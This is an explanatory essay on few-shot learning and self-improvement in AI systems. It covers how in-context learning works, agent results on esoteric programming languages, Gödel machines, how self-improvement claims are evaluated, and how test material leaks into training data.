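# Whether AI systems can learn new tasks from few examples and improve themselves

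## What is being asked

Few-shot learning is the ability of an AI system to learn a new task from a handful of examples. Self-improvement is the ability of a system to produce a better version of itself, or of its own output, without people doing the work. Developers and commentators credit current AI systems with both, and either claim can be true in one sense and false in another. For example, an agent that corrects a bug in its own program and an agent that rewrites its procedure for finding bugs have both improved something, but evidence of one ability is hardly evidence of the other.

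### Models, prompts and agents

Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that made few-shot learning famous, has 175 billion of them. In pretraining, a computer runs the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts a task, the attempts are scored, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring output more likely. When an automatic check can do the scoring, as with a sum or a program that must pass tests, practitioners call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting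 the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with recent gains in coding and mathematics, but adds that these gains don't imply that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but the prompt changes from one use to the next. The prompt is the text that a user or surrounding software gives the model, including instructions, documents, worked examples, and the conversation so far. In-context learning is doing a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the weights. It can look just like everyday learning because scores rise as examples are added, but the model itself is the same as before once the prompt is removed.

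*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "agent" to mean a model inside a loop. The model reads the state of its surroundings (files, tool outputs, error messages), takes an action such as running some code, reads the result, and continues until a stopping rule applies. A model that answers once and stops is not an agent. The scaffold, which the survey calls a "harness", is everything around the model that makes this loop possible, including the standing instructions, the tools, the memory and the code that runs the loop. Both people and the agent can read and edit the scaffold directly, so it is the part of itself that the agent can change most easily.

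### An agent and a strange programming language

One way to test whether an AI system can learn from few examples is to ask it to write programs in a language it has barely seen, such as Brainfuck. Brainfuck has eight commands, which operate on a tape of memory cells, and can in principle compute anything Python can, though the programs are much longer. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five leading models of the time on 80 programming problems, such as adding two integers or counting the primes up to N, in Brainfuck and four other esoteric languages. Each model received the language's documentation and, in the few-shot condition, three solved examples. A problem counted as solved only if the program gave the right output on all six tests. The best models solved every problem in Python. In Brainfuck, with three examples in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 2 of the 80. Averaged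 over models and languages, adding the examples raised the share of problems solved by 0.8 percentage points compared with documentation alone.

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, then gave the same 80 problems to agents. Each agent could edit files, run its programs in a local interpreter without limit, and submit up to three times per problem to hidden tests. GPT-5.4 now solved 79 of 80 in Brainfuck. The weakest of the six agents, Kimi K2.5, solved only 4, so being able to run and revise programs was not enough by itself. The strongest agents mostly avoided writing Brainfuck directly. They wrote Python programs that print Brainfuck, debugged those, and reused the pieces from problem to problem. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4 dropped to 29 of 80.

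GPT-5.4 has not learned Brainfuck if we judge by the bare prompt, has learned it almost perfectly if we judge by the agent's results, and has learned it somewhat if we judge by the run without Python generators. These answers are consistent because each comes from a different test.

### Learning a new task from few examples

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, used handwriting to study learning from a single example. They showed people one image of a character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to pick out another drawing of it from a set of 20 characters. People chose wrongly 4.5 percent of the time. The error rate was 13.5 percent for a deep convolutional network, then the leading approach to image recognition, and 3.3 percent for the researchers' own program, which represents each character as a short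 sequence of pen strokes. Both programs had already trained on characters from 30 other alphabets. When they trained on only five, the network's error rate rose to between 22 and 24 percent, while the stroke-based program's stayed near 4 percent. The number of examples given in the test is therefore only a small part of what explains a system's performance. Its earlier training also matters, as does any knowledge its designers built in, which here was that people write characters with pen strokes.

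Five years later Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) took up the question for language models in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Researchers had usually fine-tuned a model for each task, training its weights further on thousands or hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues left GPT-3's weights unchanged and put as many examples in the prompt as would fit, typically 10 to 100. In one puzzle the model had to recover a word after someone had inserted a random symbol between each pair of letters. GPT-3 got 8 percent right with only an instruction, 45 percent with one example and 67 percent with a hundred. When it had to recover words spelled backwards, it stayed below 1 percent however many examples it had.

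Brown and colleagues took the rising scores as a sign that the model learns such puzzles on the spot, since the puzzles are unlikely to occur in the training text, though they could not confirm that. By contrast, they thought the model must have learned to translate during pretraining. Learning the puzzles on the spot would be task learning, in which the model acquires from the examples a rule it did not already have. Translation would be task recognition, in which the model uses the examples to identify a task it already knows. Brown and colleagues expected most tasks to fall somewhere between the two, but left open where.

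The claim that a system "learns new tasks from few examples" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what counts as a new task, how many examples count as few, and whether the learning has to last.

It is hard to establish whether a task is new to a model. On the code-hosting site GitHub, 2,028 projects carry the Brainfuck tag, against 684,596 for Python, so the language is rare but not absent. Because the companies do not disclose their training data, nobody outside can tell how much Brainfuck the models have seen. Sharma and colleagues therefore make no formal claim of novelty. The problems, such as sorting integers, date from the early days of computing. Showing that a model learned a language from nothing would ideally require one invented after the model's training ended, but Brainfuck is enough for testing whether an agent will cope with a company's obscure in-house language.

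The meaning of "few" is just as unclear. The agents received no solved examples, but they had unlimited trial runs, each of which returned information, so their task wasn't necessarily harder than learning from three examples. Sample efficiency, the amount of skill a learner gains per example or action, is only meaningful for a stated number of examples or actions. When Sharma and colleagues capped the runs at 3, 5, 15 or 30 per problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved more problems as the cap rose, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near zero at every setting. Comparing agents at the lowest caps would test how well they learn from little information, while removing the cap would test their eventual competence.

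Whether learning lasts depends on where it is stored. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) contrasts fine-tuning on code in the new language, which puts the knowledge into the weights, with retrieval, which puts documentation into the prompt each time. An agent can also store what it learns in files, such as helper code that stays in its workspace through a session of 80 problems, but a separate session has to start without them. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a small library of helper code distilled from stronger agents' sessions, with no solved problems in it, and its Brainfuck score rose from 12 to 64 of 80 with no change to the weights. Written advice describing the same strategy left the score at 12. A test for lasting learning would first have to settle whether the workspace counts as part of the learner, then restart the agent on another day and check what it has retained.

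### Improving itself

The idea of machines that improve machines is much older than any system able to attempt it. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one and that an "explosion" would follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the better-known version. It defines an ultraintelligent machine, in a passage Salvaggio quotes, as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He did not claim to know how the later designs would work: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

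Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, supplied a mechanism, on paper. A Gödel machine is a program with two parts, one that works on problems and one that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, the environment and a utility function, for instance the expected sum of all rewards from the present step *t* to the end of the machine's life *T*:

*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

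The searcher looks for replacement code together with a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is. When it finds such a pair, the machine switches, and the new code may overwrite anything, including the searcher. Leaving the program as it is includes the option of searching further and finding something better later, so a rewrite that passes is the best available, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources. The machine must ignore every improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that such improvements can exist even with unlimited computing power, and a real machine also runs out of time and memory. To meet this standard, the Brainfuck agent would need a proof that some edit to its scaffold raises its expected score on future problems. It is hard to see which axioms about a language model's behaviour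 would yield such a proof, and present-day systems instead test their changes and measure the results.

Four questions remain: what changes, who judges the change, whether the gain persists, and whether it makes the next gain easier. The table covers each thing that could change.

| What changes | In the Brainfuck agent | What a test would compare |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | It reads an error message and corrects the program at hand | First and final drafts of the same program |
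| Memory | It saves notes or helper code for later problems | Later problems with and without the saved files |
| The scaffold | It rewrites its own instructions or tools | Old and new scaffolds around the same model |
| The weights | A training run on its own successful programs updates the model | Old and new models in the same scaffold |
| The improver | It rewrites the procedure that proposes changes | Old and new improvers, applied to identical agents with equal budgets |

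In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examine the evidence in papers on self-improving systems. They group memory, scaffold and weights as "retained state" and treat the improver separately. They also point out that a system may be able to edit its improver without making it better.

Any loop that improves a system needs a score, called the development score, to decide which changes to keep. A higher development score is poor evidence that the system has improved. If the Brainfuck agent tries a few hundred edits to its scaffold and keeps those that raise its score on the 80 problems, some will survive by luck and others because they suit only those problems. Evidence of improvement has to come from a held-out test, which uses tasks that played no part in choosing any change. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and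 more of its outputs while accuracy against hidden answers did not change. Of the 90 studies in their sample that describe their systems as recursively self-improving, 60 percent reported a held-out test.

Some checks are more reliable than others. A verifier, such as a proof checker, reliably distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The interpreter with six hidden tests is nearly as reliable, though a faulty program can pass all six. A model judge is an AI model that scores outputs, for example by reading the Brainfuck program and rating it, and it can be wrong. Held-out tasks do not fix this if the same judge or a closely related model scores them, because an error that skewed the loop will also inflate the final result.

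Chen, Wang and Qu order the methods by how long their effects last. A corrected answer lasts only until the task ends. The effects of test-time training, a brief update of the weights on the task at hand, last for a session, and changes to the scaffold can accumulate indefinitely. Harmful changes can persist too, such as a misleading note about how Brainfuck handles input.

The hardest condition, which gives recursive self-improvement its name, is that one gain should make the next one easier. Suppose the agent masters Brainfuck and moves on to Befunge-98, a language whose programs run in two dimensions across a grid. It may score higher from the first problem because it brings better tools. Only the comparison in the table's last row shows whether it has also become better at making tools. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use the term more loosely in *Recursive Self-Improvement and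 Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper. They apply it to AI systems contributing to their own improvement, whether or not one gain makes the next easier. They find that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

Chen, Wang and Qu instead distinguish mainly between bounded self-refinement and open-ended self-improvement. A bounded process improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, so it tends to stabilize and outsiders can measure it. An open-ended process also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, and has no fixed external reference. A Brainfuck agent that keeps whatever passes somebody else's tests is bounded. It becomes open-ended if it also writes the tests and revises its idea of a good program. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers describe bounded processes,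 most of them with an automatic signal and people auditing the outcome. That proportion is rough, since the sorting relied largely on keyword rules and a single annotator, and companies publish only part of what they do. The distinction also blurs in places, because a system can change how it improves without changing the criteria for improvement, or the reverse. A Gödel machine, for example, may rewrite all of its machinery, but each rewrite is judged by the utility function in force when the machine makes it.

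## How a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt

Suppose a prompt contains three film reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth review with nothing after it. A language model processes this like any other text. It splits the prompt into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through layers, each of which revises every list using the lists at earlier positions. The model uses the final list at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token, and ideally the correct label gets the highest probability. Since the weights stay fixed, whatever the model has picked up from the three examples exists only in the intermediate lists.

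Most current language models are transformers, a type of network in which components called attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head scores how well the list of numbers at the current position matches the list at each earlier position, then brings in information mainly from the best matches. Weights set in training determine what matches and what information the head brings in.

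### A circuit that copies

The best-understood part of this mechanism is a pair of attention heads that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) traced in small transformers. Suppose the model has to continue the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A head in an early layer has copied into each position a record of the previous token, so the position holding "sat" also records that it follows "cat". Because the current token is "cat", a head in a later layer, the induction head, searches the earlier positions for that record, finds it at "sat", and raises the probability of "sat" as the next token. Once "sat" is added, the same two steps produce "on".

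This circuit isn't specific to cats and works equally well on a random string that the model has never processed before. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, when a random sequence repeats, attends to the token that followed the current token the first time and makes it more probable. This already counts as a very limited kind of learning, because the order of the random tokens is in the prompt and not in the weights.

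Sorting film reviews would take a looser version, in which the head finds an earlier review *similar* to the current one and copies its label. Olsson and colleagues proposed that circuits of this sort carry out most in-context learning in large models. They studied 34 transformers during training and measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measure jumped suddenly early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models they had only correlations, and they called the whole case preliminary.

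Later experiments support the narrow claim but weaken the broad one. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance once their induction heads were switched off. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion weights got much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance.

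Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two models of a billion weights each on the same text. For one of them, they masked, or removed from the training signal, every token that an induction head could have predicted, about 32 percent of the total. That model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's. According to the paper, the number of masked tokens alone can't explain this, because a control run masked equally many at random. The model still learned to do tasks such as naming a country's capital from examples, and at about the same point in training as the ordinary model. When no example in the prompt contained the answer, it did better than the ordinary model on 26 of the 28 tasks where the two differed significantly.

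The same model got worse over training on the 500th-token measure, so much of the sudden jump in that measure was improvement at copying, which is only one part of in-context learning. Another set of heads, called function-vector heads, appears to matter more for tasks like the capitals example. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that the two sets are distinct but correlated. Sahin and colleagues report from the same work that removing the function-vector heads does more damage than removing the other set.

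### Inference over familiar tasks

Copying can't explain how a model that has read "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", a word that appears nowhere in the prompt. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that pretraining text comes in coherent documents. To predict the next word of a biography, it helps to work out that the document is a biography, in which a nationality tends to follow a name. Examples in a prompt are evidence of the same sort. The model infers which task they come from and answers accordingly:

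p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The sum runs over all the tasks the model knows. As examples accumulate, p(task | prompt) concentrates on one of them.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the model has two candidate tasks for the film reviews. In the ordinary task good reviews are "positive", and in the inverted task they are "negative". Inverted labels are rare in text, so the ordinary task starts with probability 0.99 and the inverted one with 0.01. Suppose also that one label in ten is wrong under either task. A good review is then labelled "negative" with probability 0.9 under the inverted task and 0.1 under the ordinary one. The odds on the inverted task start at 1 to 99, and each such example multiplies them by 9, the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1.

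| Inverted examples in the prompt | Odds on the inverted task | Probability of the inverted task | Probability that the next label is inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 9 to 99 | 8% | 17% |
| 2 | 81 to 99 | 45% | 46% |
| 3 | 729 to 99 | 88% | 80% |
| 4 | 6,561 to 99 | 99% | 89% |

The model's preferred answer flips between the second example and the third. The model already had the inverted rule, and the examples only made it more probable, although an observer could mistake the flip for rapid learning of a new rule. If the inverted task had started with a probability of one in ten thousand, the model would have needed five examples to raise it to about 85 percent. If the probability had started at zero, no number of examples would have raised it.

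Xie and colleagues tested the idea on artificial text. They defined five "concepts", each a set of probabilities for which token follows which, and generated a thousand documents from them. Small transformers trained on these documents were more accurate when prompts contained more examples and when the examples were longer. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five concepts that weren't used in training. That agrees with the theory, which assumes that the training data includes the task in the prompt.

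Recent evidence suggests that larger language models also behave roughly like this. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) fits a formula for updating beliefs to a model that reads financial sentences with inverted sentiment labels. The formula predicts how much probability the model puts on inverted answers, and these predictions correlate at 0.96 with the model's actual behaviour on data left out of the fit. The model also needed substantially more examples to adopt the inverted labels than to adopt a persona, as one would expect if inversion starts with a lower prior. However, the formula is fitted only to behaviour, and a quite different internal process could produce the same curve.

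### Random labels and inverted labels

If examples mainly identify a task the model already knows, their labels may not need to be right. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* with six language models, including GPT-3, each used in two ways, on up to 26 datasets. They put 16 examples in the prompt and replaced the labels with random ones. Scores fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification. Other changes often lowered scores more. Taking the example texts from an unrelated source usually lowered them by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models had to produce the label directly.

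Min and colleagues argued that whether such a model learns while in use depends on what counts as learning. In their view, the model adapts to the kind of text, the set of labels and the format in the examples, but does not capture the link between inputs and labels that the examples demonstrate.

Random labels alone can't establish the strict answer. In the worked example above, a correctly labelled review and an inverted one cancel out, so an even mixture leaves the ordinary task at 99 percent. A model that ignores how reviews and labels are paired will therefore behave the same way as one that tracks the pairing and finds no pattern. Inverting *every* label distinguishes the two. Min and colleagues also tested this, and the result depended on the model and the task. One model lost nearly 10 points on one type of task, while others kept more than 90 percent of the benefit of having examples.

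Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, made the distinction between task recognition and task learning precise. A model that relies on task recognition alone makes use of the inputs *x*ᵢ and the labels *y*ᵢ in the examples, but not of which label belongs to which input:

p(*y* | *x*, {(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)}) = p(*y* | *x*, {*x*ᵢ}, {*y*ᵢ})

Task learning depends on how the examples pair inputs with labels. To isolate task learning, Pan and colleagues removed the instructions and replaced labels such as "positive" with arbitrary numbers, reassigned for every prompt. The model could then succeed only by working out from the pairs what each number stood for. They compared this setup with random labels on 16 datasets, using models with 350 million to 175 billion weights.

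Even the smallest models beat chance with random labels, but larger models and more examples didn't help much. When the labels were replaced with arbitrary numbers, small models did badly, but large ones improved steadily with more examples. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and Meta's 66-billion-weight OPT model did as well with arbitrary numbers as with the normal labels. So Min and colleagues' result describes part of what models do, and that part matters less as models grow.

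It isn't clear that even this amounts to learning a new task. The model could already sort reviews by sentiment, and it learns only new names for the two categories. Pan and colleagues concede that some of what they measured might be an advanced form of recognition. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue the same in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, because the models in their experiments learned abstract labels only when the test data resembled the training data.

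Inverted labels are a harder test because the new mapping contradicts the old one. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights on inverted labels and concluded that such models cannot learn the inversion from a few examples. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. This rate counts answers that match both the true label and the inverted one, which is impossible, so it would be zero even for a model that inverted every label perfectly. The raw figures are more informative. Without examples, a Llama model with 8 billion weights gave the correct label for about 90 percent of film reviews. After eight inverted examples, it gave the correct label for 47 percent and the inverted label for 53 percent. The prompt also included an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review, which conflicted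 with the examples.

Eight examples that each supported the inverted task by 9 to 1 would have made it almost certain. If we very loosely treat the 53 percent as the model's degree of belief, and keep the prior at 0.01, each example supported the inverted task by slightly less than 2 to 1, so the model was moving towards it slowly.

Other tests of small models give mixed results. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) finds that every model it tested improved at label-inverted versions of one group of tasks, including two models with only about 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights that depart from the standard transformer design. But *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that on a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, prompting alone "struggles severely" when "yes" and "no" are swapped, while updating the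 weights works much better. Small models can evidently invert labels from a prompt, but whether they do depends on the task and the instructions. The leading models of 2026 are much larger and may well invert labels more readily, if the trend with size that Pan and colleagues found for arbitrary labels also holds for inverted ones.

Recognition and learning also seem to be partly separate inside the model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) identified one group of attention heads that moves the model's internal state towards the set of labels the task uses, and another that then turns it towards the right label within that set. The two abilities may even interfere with each other. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that they compete during pretraining, and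 that models with more competition tended to be worse at in-context learning.

### Fitting a rule with fixed weights

With real language it is hard to know which rules a model already has, so several groups used arithmetic instead. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer from scratch on only linear functions. Each function has a hidden vector *w* of 20 numbers. An input *x* is another 20 numbers, and the output *y* = *w*·*x* is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Each prompt uses a new random *w*. It contains pairs (*x*, *y*) computed with that *w*, followed by a new *x* whose *y* the model has to predict.

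Twenty exact examples are enough to determine 20 unknowns, so least squares, the textbook method for this problem, reaches zero error with 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Its training included 32 million vectors, but picking the best of them would have left an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues trained it on only 10,000 different vectors, it did about as well, although the best of those would have left an error of 0.5. The model must therefore have been computing an answer from the examples rather than looking one up.

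How can a network do that without changing its weights? Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a transformer can hold a provisional *w* in its intermediate lists and improve it there. One way to improve it is gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step correction that developers use to train the network in the first place. Leaving out a term that keeps *w* small, one step is

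*w*′ = *w* + 2α(*y* − *w*·*x*)*x*

where α sets the step size. The bracket is the current prediction error. With a single unknown whose true value is 3, start from *w* = 0 and take α = 0.1. The example *x* = 2, *y* = 6 gives an error of 6 and moves *w* to 2.4. Next, *x* = 1, *y* = 3 gives an error of 0.6 and moves it to 2.52. A few layers can carry out one such step, and stacking more layers gives more steps. The weights of the transformer contain the procedure, and the provisional *w* is what it learns from the prompt.

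A proof that a network could work this way doesn't show that training produces such a network. von Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, report strong evidence that it does in simplified transformers trained on simple regression. Akyürek and colleagues found that their trained models matched full least squares much better than they matched a single step of gradient descent, and that the best match changed with the network's depth and the noise in the data. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a faster method that also accounts for the curvature of the error. Researchers disagree about which algorithm the network runs, but all sides accept that a network with fixed weights can fit a rule to data it has just received.

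These models had a great advantage because they were trained only to fit linear functions, so even with a new *w*, the type of problem was familiar. When Wang, Wang and colleagues tested transformers on learning functions outside the families they had trained on, the models struggled. They behaved as though they were fitting the nearest function of a familiar type, much as someone who knows only straight lines would fit the best one to a curve.

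### How varied training changes what a model does

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) connect the inference and learning-algorithm accounts in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers on noisy linear functions with 8 unknown coefficients, drew the coefficients for each prompt from a fixed list of *M* vectors, and varied *M*. This setup allows two ideal strategies.

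One strategy applies the reasoning from the film-review example to *M* tasks instead of two. It averages the stored vectors, weighting each in proportion to exp(−*S*/2σ²), where *S* is that vector's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the noise variance. No strategy does better on the training tasks. The other strategy is ridge regression, a form of least squares that favours small values of *w*. It does not use the list of stored vectors, and it is the best strategy if *w* is drawn from a bell-shaped distribution over all possible vectors.

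When *M* was small, up to about 64, the transformers behaved like the first strategy, doing very well on the listed vectors and badly on new ones. As *M* grew, they moved towards ridge regression, with a clear change somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors. Further training on the same list made the model depend more on that list when *M* was below this range, but made it better at vectors it had never seen when *M* was above it. This is surprising because the training objective rewarded performance only on the listed vectors, where the more general method does slightly worse.

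The exact threshold is specific to this experiment. It changed with the size of the network and the training settings, and Garg and colleagues' model succeeded with 10,000 vectors in a noise-free version. The broader pattern has held up, though. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used a different measure of variety and again saw a switch from a specialised solution to one that covers the whole space of tasks, including in some nonlinear problems. Variety also has a drawback. The theory in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) implies that giving rare tasks a larger share of the training data makes a model better at picking the right task but worse at generalising when data is limited.

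Ridge regression is a case of Bayesian inference with a prior spread over every possible *w*, so the two accounts agree on how examples should change the answer. They differ on which vectors the model can choose from. A model that can choose among all possible vectors is learning a linear function in the ordinary sense of "learning".

Nobody knows the value of *M* for a model trained on a large part of the internet, or how to count its tasks. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu et al., 2025) concludes that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but falls short of an independent, general-purpose algorithm. Its evidence comes partly from pure pattern tasks, which require no facts that the model might have picked up from that text. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, but finds in a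 large set of experiments that it generalises poorly to unseen tasks. Accuracy varied widely between formally similar tasks, which would be odd if the model were running one general procedure.

### Hundreds of examples

Prompts can now hold hundreds or thousands of examples, up from a few dozen. The extra examples should help a lot if the model is learning the task from them, but little if it is only recognizing a task it already knows. Min and colleagues found that scores leveled off after about eight examples, whereas Pan and colleagues found that large models given arbitrary labels kept improving as examples were added, up to the maximum of 32.

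More examples help only up to a point, at least in small open models. According to *AdapShot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered 76 percent of the questions in a science quiz correctly with 256 examples and 73 percent with 512. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, did best on most tasks with 256 to 512. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) also reports that performance rises and then falls, dropping sharply beyond 900 examples, though a model with 14 billion weights declined less than one with 7 billion. Neither account of in-context learning predicts this decline. Further examples of the same task may not help an ideal reasoner, but on average they do no harm. More likely, the models have trouble using very long prompts, and the decline may shrink as models improve.

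Examples also can't supply information they don't contain. *AdapShot* found that Llama-3.2-3B answered only 23 percent of a set of trivia questions even with 1,024 examples in the prompt. The examples show what an answer should look like, but they rarely include the fact needed to answer the next question. By contrast, *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* describes a case in which three examples in the prompt worked as well as tuning the model on 5,000. Three examples seem too few to teach that much, so the model presumably had most of the skill already.

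### A model that has seen every task

If a model's training had already contained every task anyone would ever set it, the model would identify each task after two or three examples and answer correctly. It would look like a perfect few-shot learner, even though it would never learn a rule it didn't already have.

No list could contain every possible task. Ten yes-or-no features combine in 1,024 ways, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for giving a yes-or-no answer based on them, a number with 309 digits. A full list would also be useless. For every rule that fits the examples and answers "yes" to a new case, another fits them equally well and answers "no", so a model that treated all the rules as equally likely could only guess. To look like a good learner, the model needs a list of the tasks people actually set, weighted by roughly how often they set them. That list is far smaller, and pretraining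 text may cover a good deal of it.

If a model only chooses from a finite list of tasks it learned in training, and the tasks vary continuously, it will be left with an error that further examples cannot remove. Garg and colleagues used this to rule out lookup. Another test is to withhold some tasks from training and try the model on them, as Xie and colleagues and Raventós and colleagues did, but only a developer could do this with a leading model. An outsider can change a familiar task in ways that leave its logic intact, such as renaming or inverting the labels, and see whether the model's score drops sharply. It is also possible to check whether the prompt is bringing back memorised text. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, found that adding examples often does this, and that where examples improved performance, the improvement correlated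 strongly with how much memorised data surfaced. This doesn't show that memorisation caused the improvement, since familiar material might be easier for other reasons too. The most direct test is to give the model a task invented after its training ended.

None of these tests would identify a model that had already learned every task, including the inverted tasks and those not yet invented. In the regression experiment, the averaging strategy approaches ridge regression as the list of tasks grows, until their answers to any prompt are indistinguishable. Only the training record or an examination of the model's internal workings could then show whether the model was choosing among tasks it had already learned or fitting a new one to the examples.

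One reply is that people also fail the thought experiment's standard. Someone who learns a new card game selects and combines ideas they already have, such as taking turns, following suit and keeping score. People in Lake and colleagues' handwriting experiment could recognise an unfamiliar character from one image partly because they already knew how pen strokes work. Xie and colleagues suggest that language models might similarly handle an unseen task by combining familiar content with a familiar operation, such as copying or reordering. In Tong's (2026) theoretical analysis, *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, examples help a model retrieve tasks it knows, and it can combine simple tasks into more complex ones when it writes out intermediate steps.

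The reply holds for combining old parts into a new rule, but not for selecting a finished one. A model that assembles a rule it did not have before has learned a task by the definition used here, even if all the parts are old. Retrieving a finished rule is not learning, just as a person who recalls the rules of whist on seeing a hand dealt is not learning the game. The thought experiment is therefore troubling only to the extent that training supplied finished rules.

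Researchers can test how well models combine what they know, and a model that has the knowledge a task requires can still fail to put it together. GPT-5.4 could already program and had the documentation for the programming language Brainfuck in its prompt, but it solved hardly any of Sharma and Chopra's problems until it could run and revise its programs.

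## Whether the task is really new

A puzzle that someone wrote this morning is in no model's training data, but it may differ from many older puzzles only in its numbers. Whether a model that solves it has learned anything depends on what is new about the puzzle. The table lists four degrees of novelty, from smallest to greatest.

| What is new | Example | How test builders try to guarantee it | How training can undo it |
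|---|---|---|---|
| The instance | Another pair of numbers to add | Generate it at random | Practice on other instances of the task |
| The combination of rules | Cropping a picture, then enlarging the shapes in it | Combine steps in ways that public examples do not | Practice on many generated combinations |
| The rule | A transformation that no earlier puzzle used | Write each puzzle by hand, compare it with the others, keep it secret | Practice on puzzles that happen to share the rule |
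| The body of knowledge | The laws of an invented country | Invent it, alter real facts, or use obscure sources | Training on the document or its source |

Whether a task is a new combination of known steps or a new rule depends on which steps count as basic. Recolouring shapes by their number of holes is a new combination for a system that can already count holes and recolour shapes, but a new rule for one that can't count. In both cases, working out what to do from examples is task learning.

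Benchmark builders can at least check whether a puzzle's rule duplicates another in their own set. For the grid puzzles in *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) compared candidate puzzles side by side and treated two as duplicates if one program would probably solve both. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) automates the comparison by writing each rule as a small program that must behave differently from every other rule on a fixed set of grids. Neither method checks whether a model has already seen the rule in training.

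### How tests leak

Contamination is the presence of test material in training data. The clearest case is a test that is on the public internet. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether models can repair bugs in real software projects. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models named the faulty file from the bug report alone. The models did this far more often for projects in the benchmark than for others, which suggests that they had memorised some of the benchmark's code.

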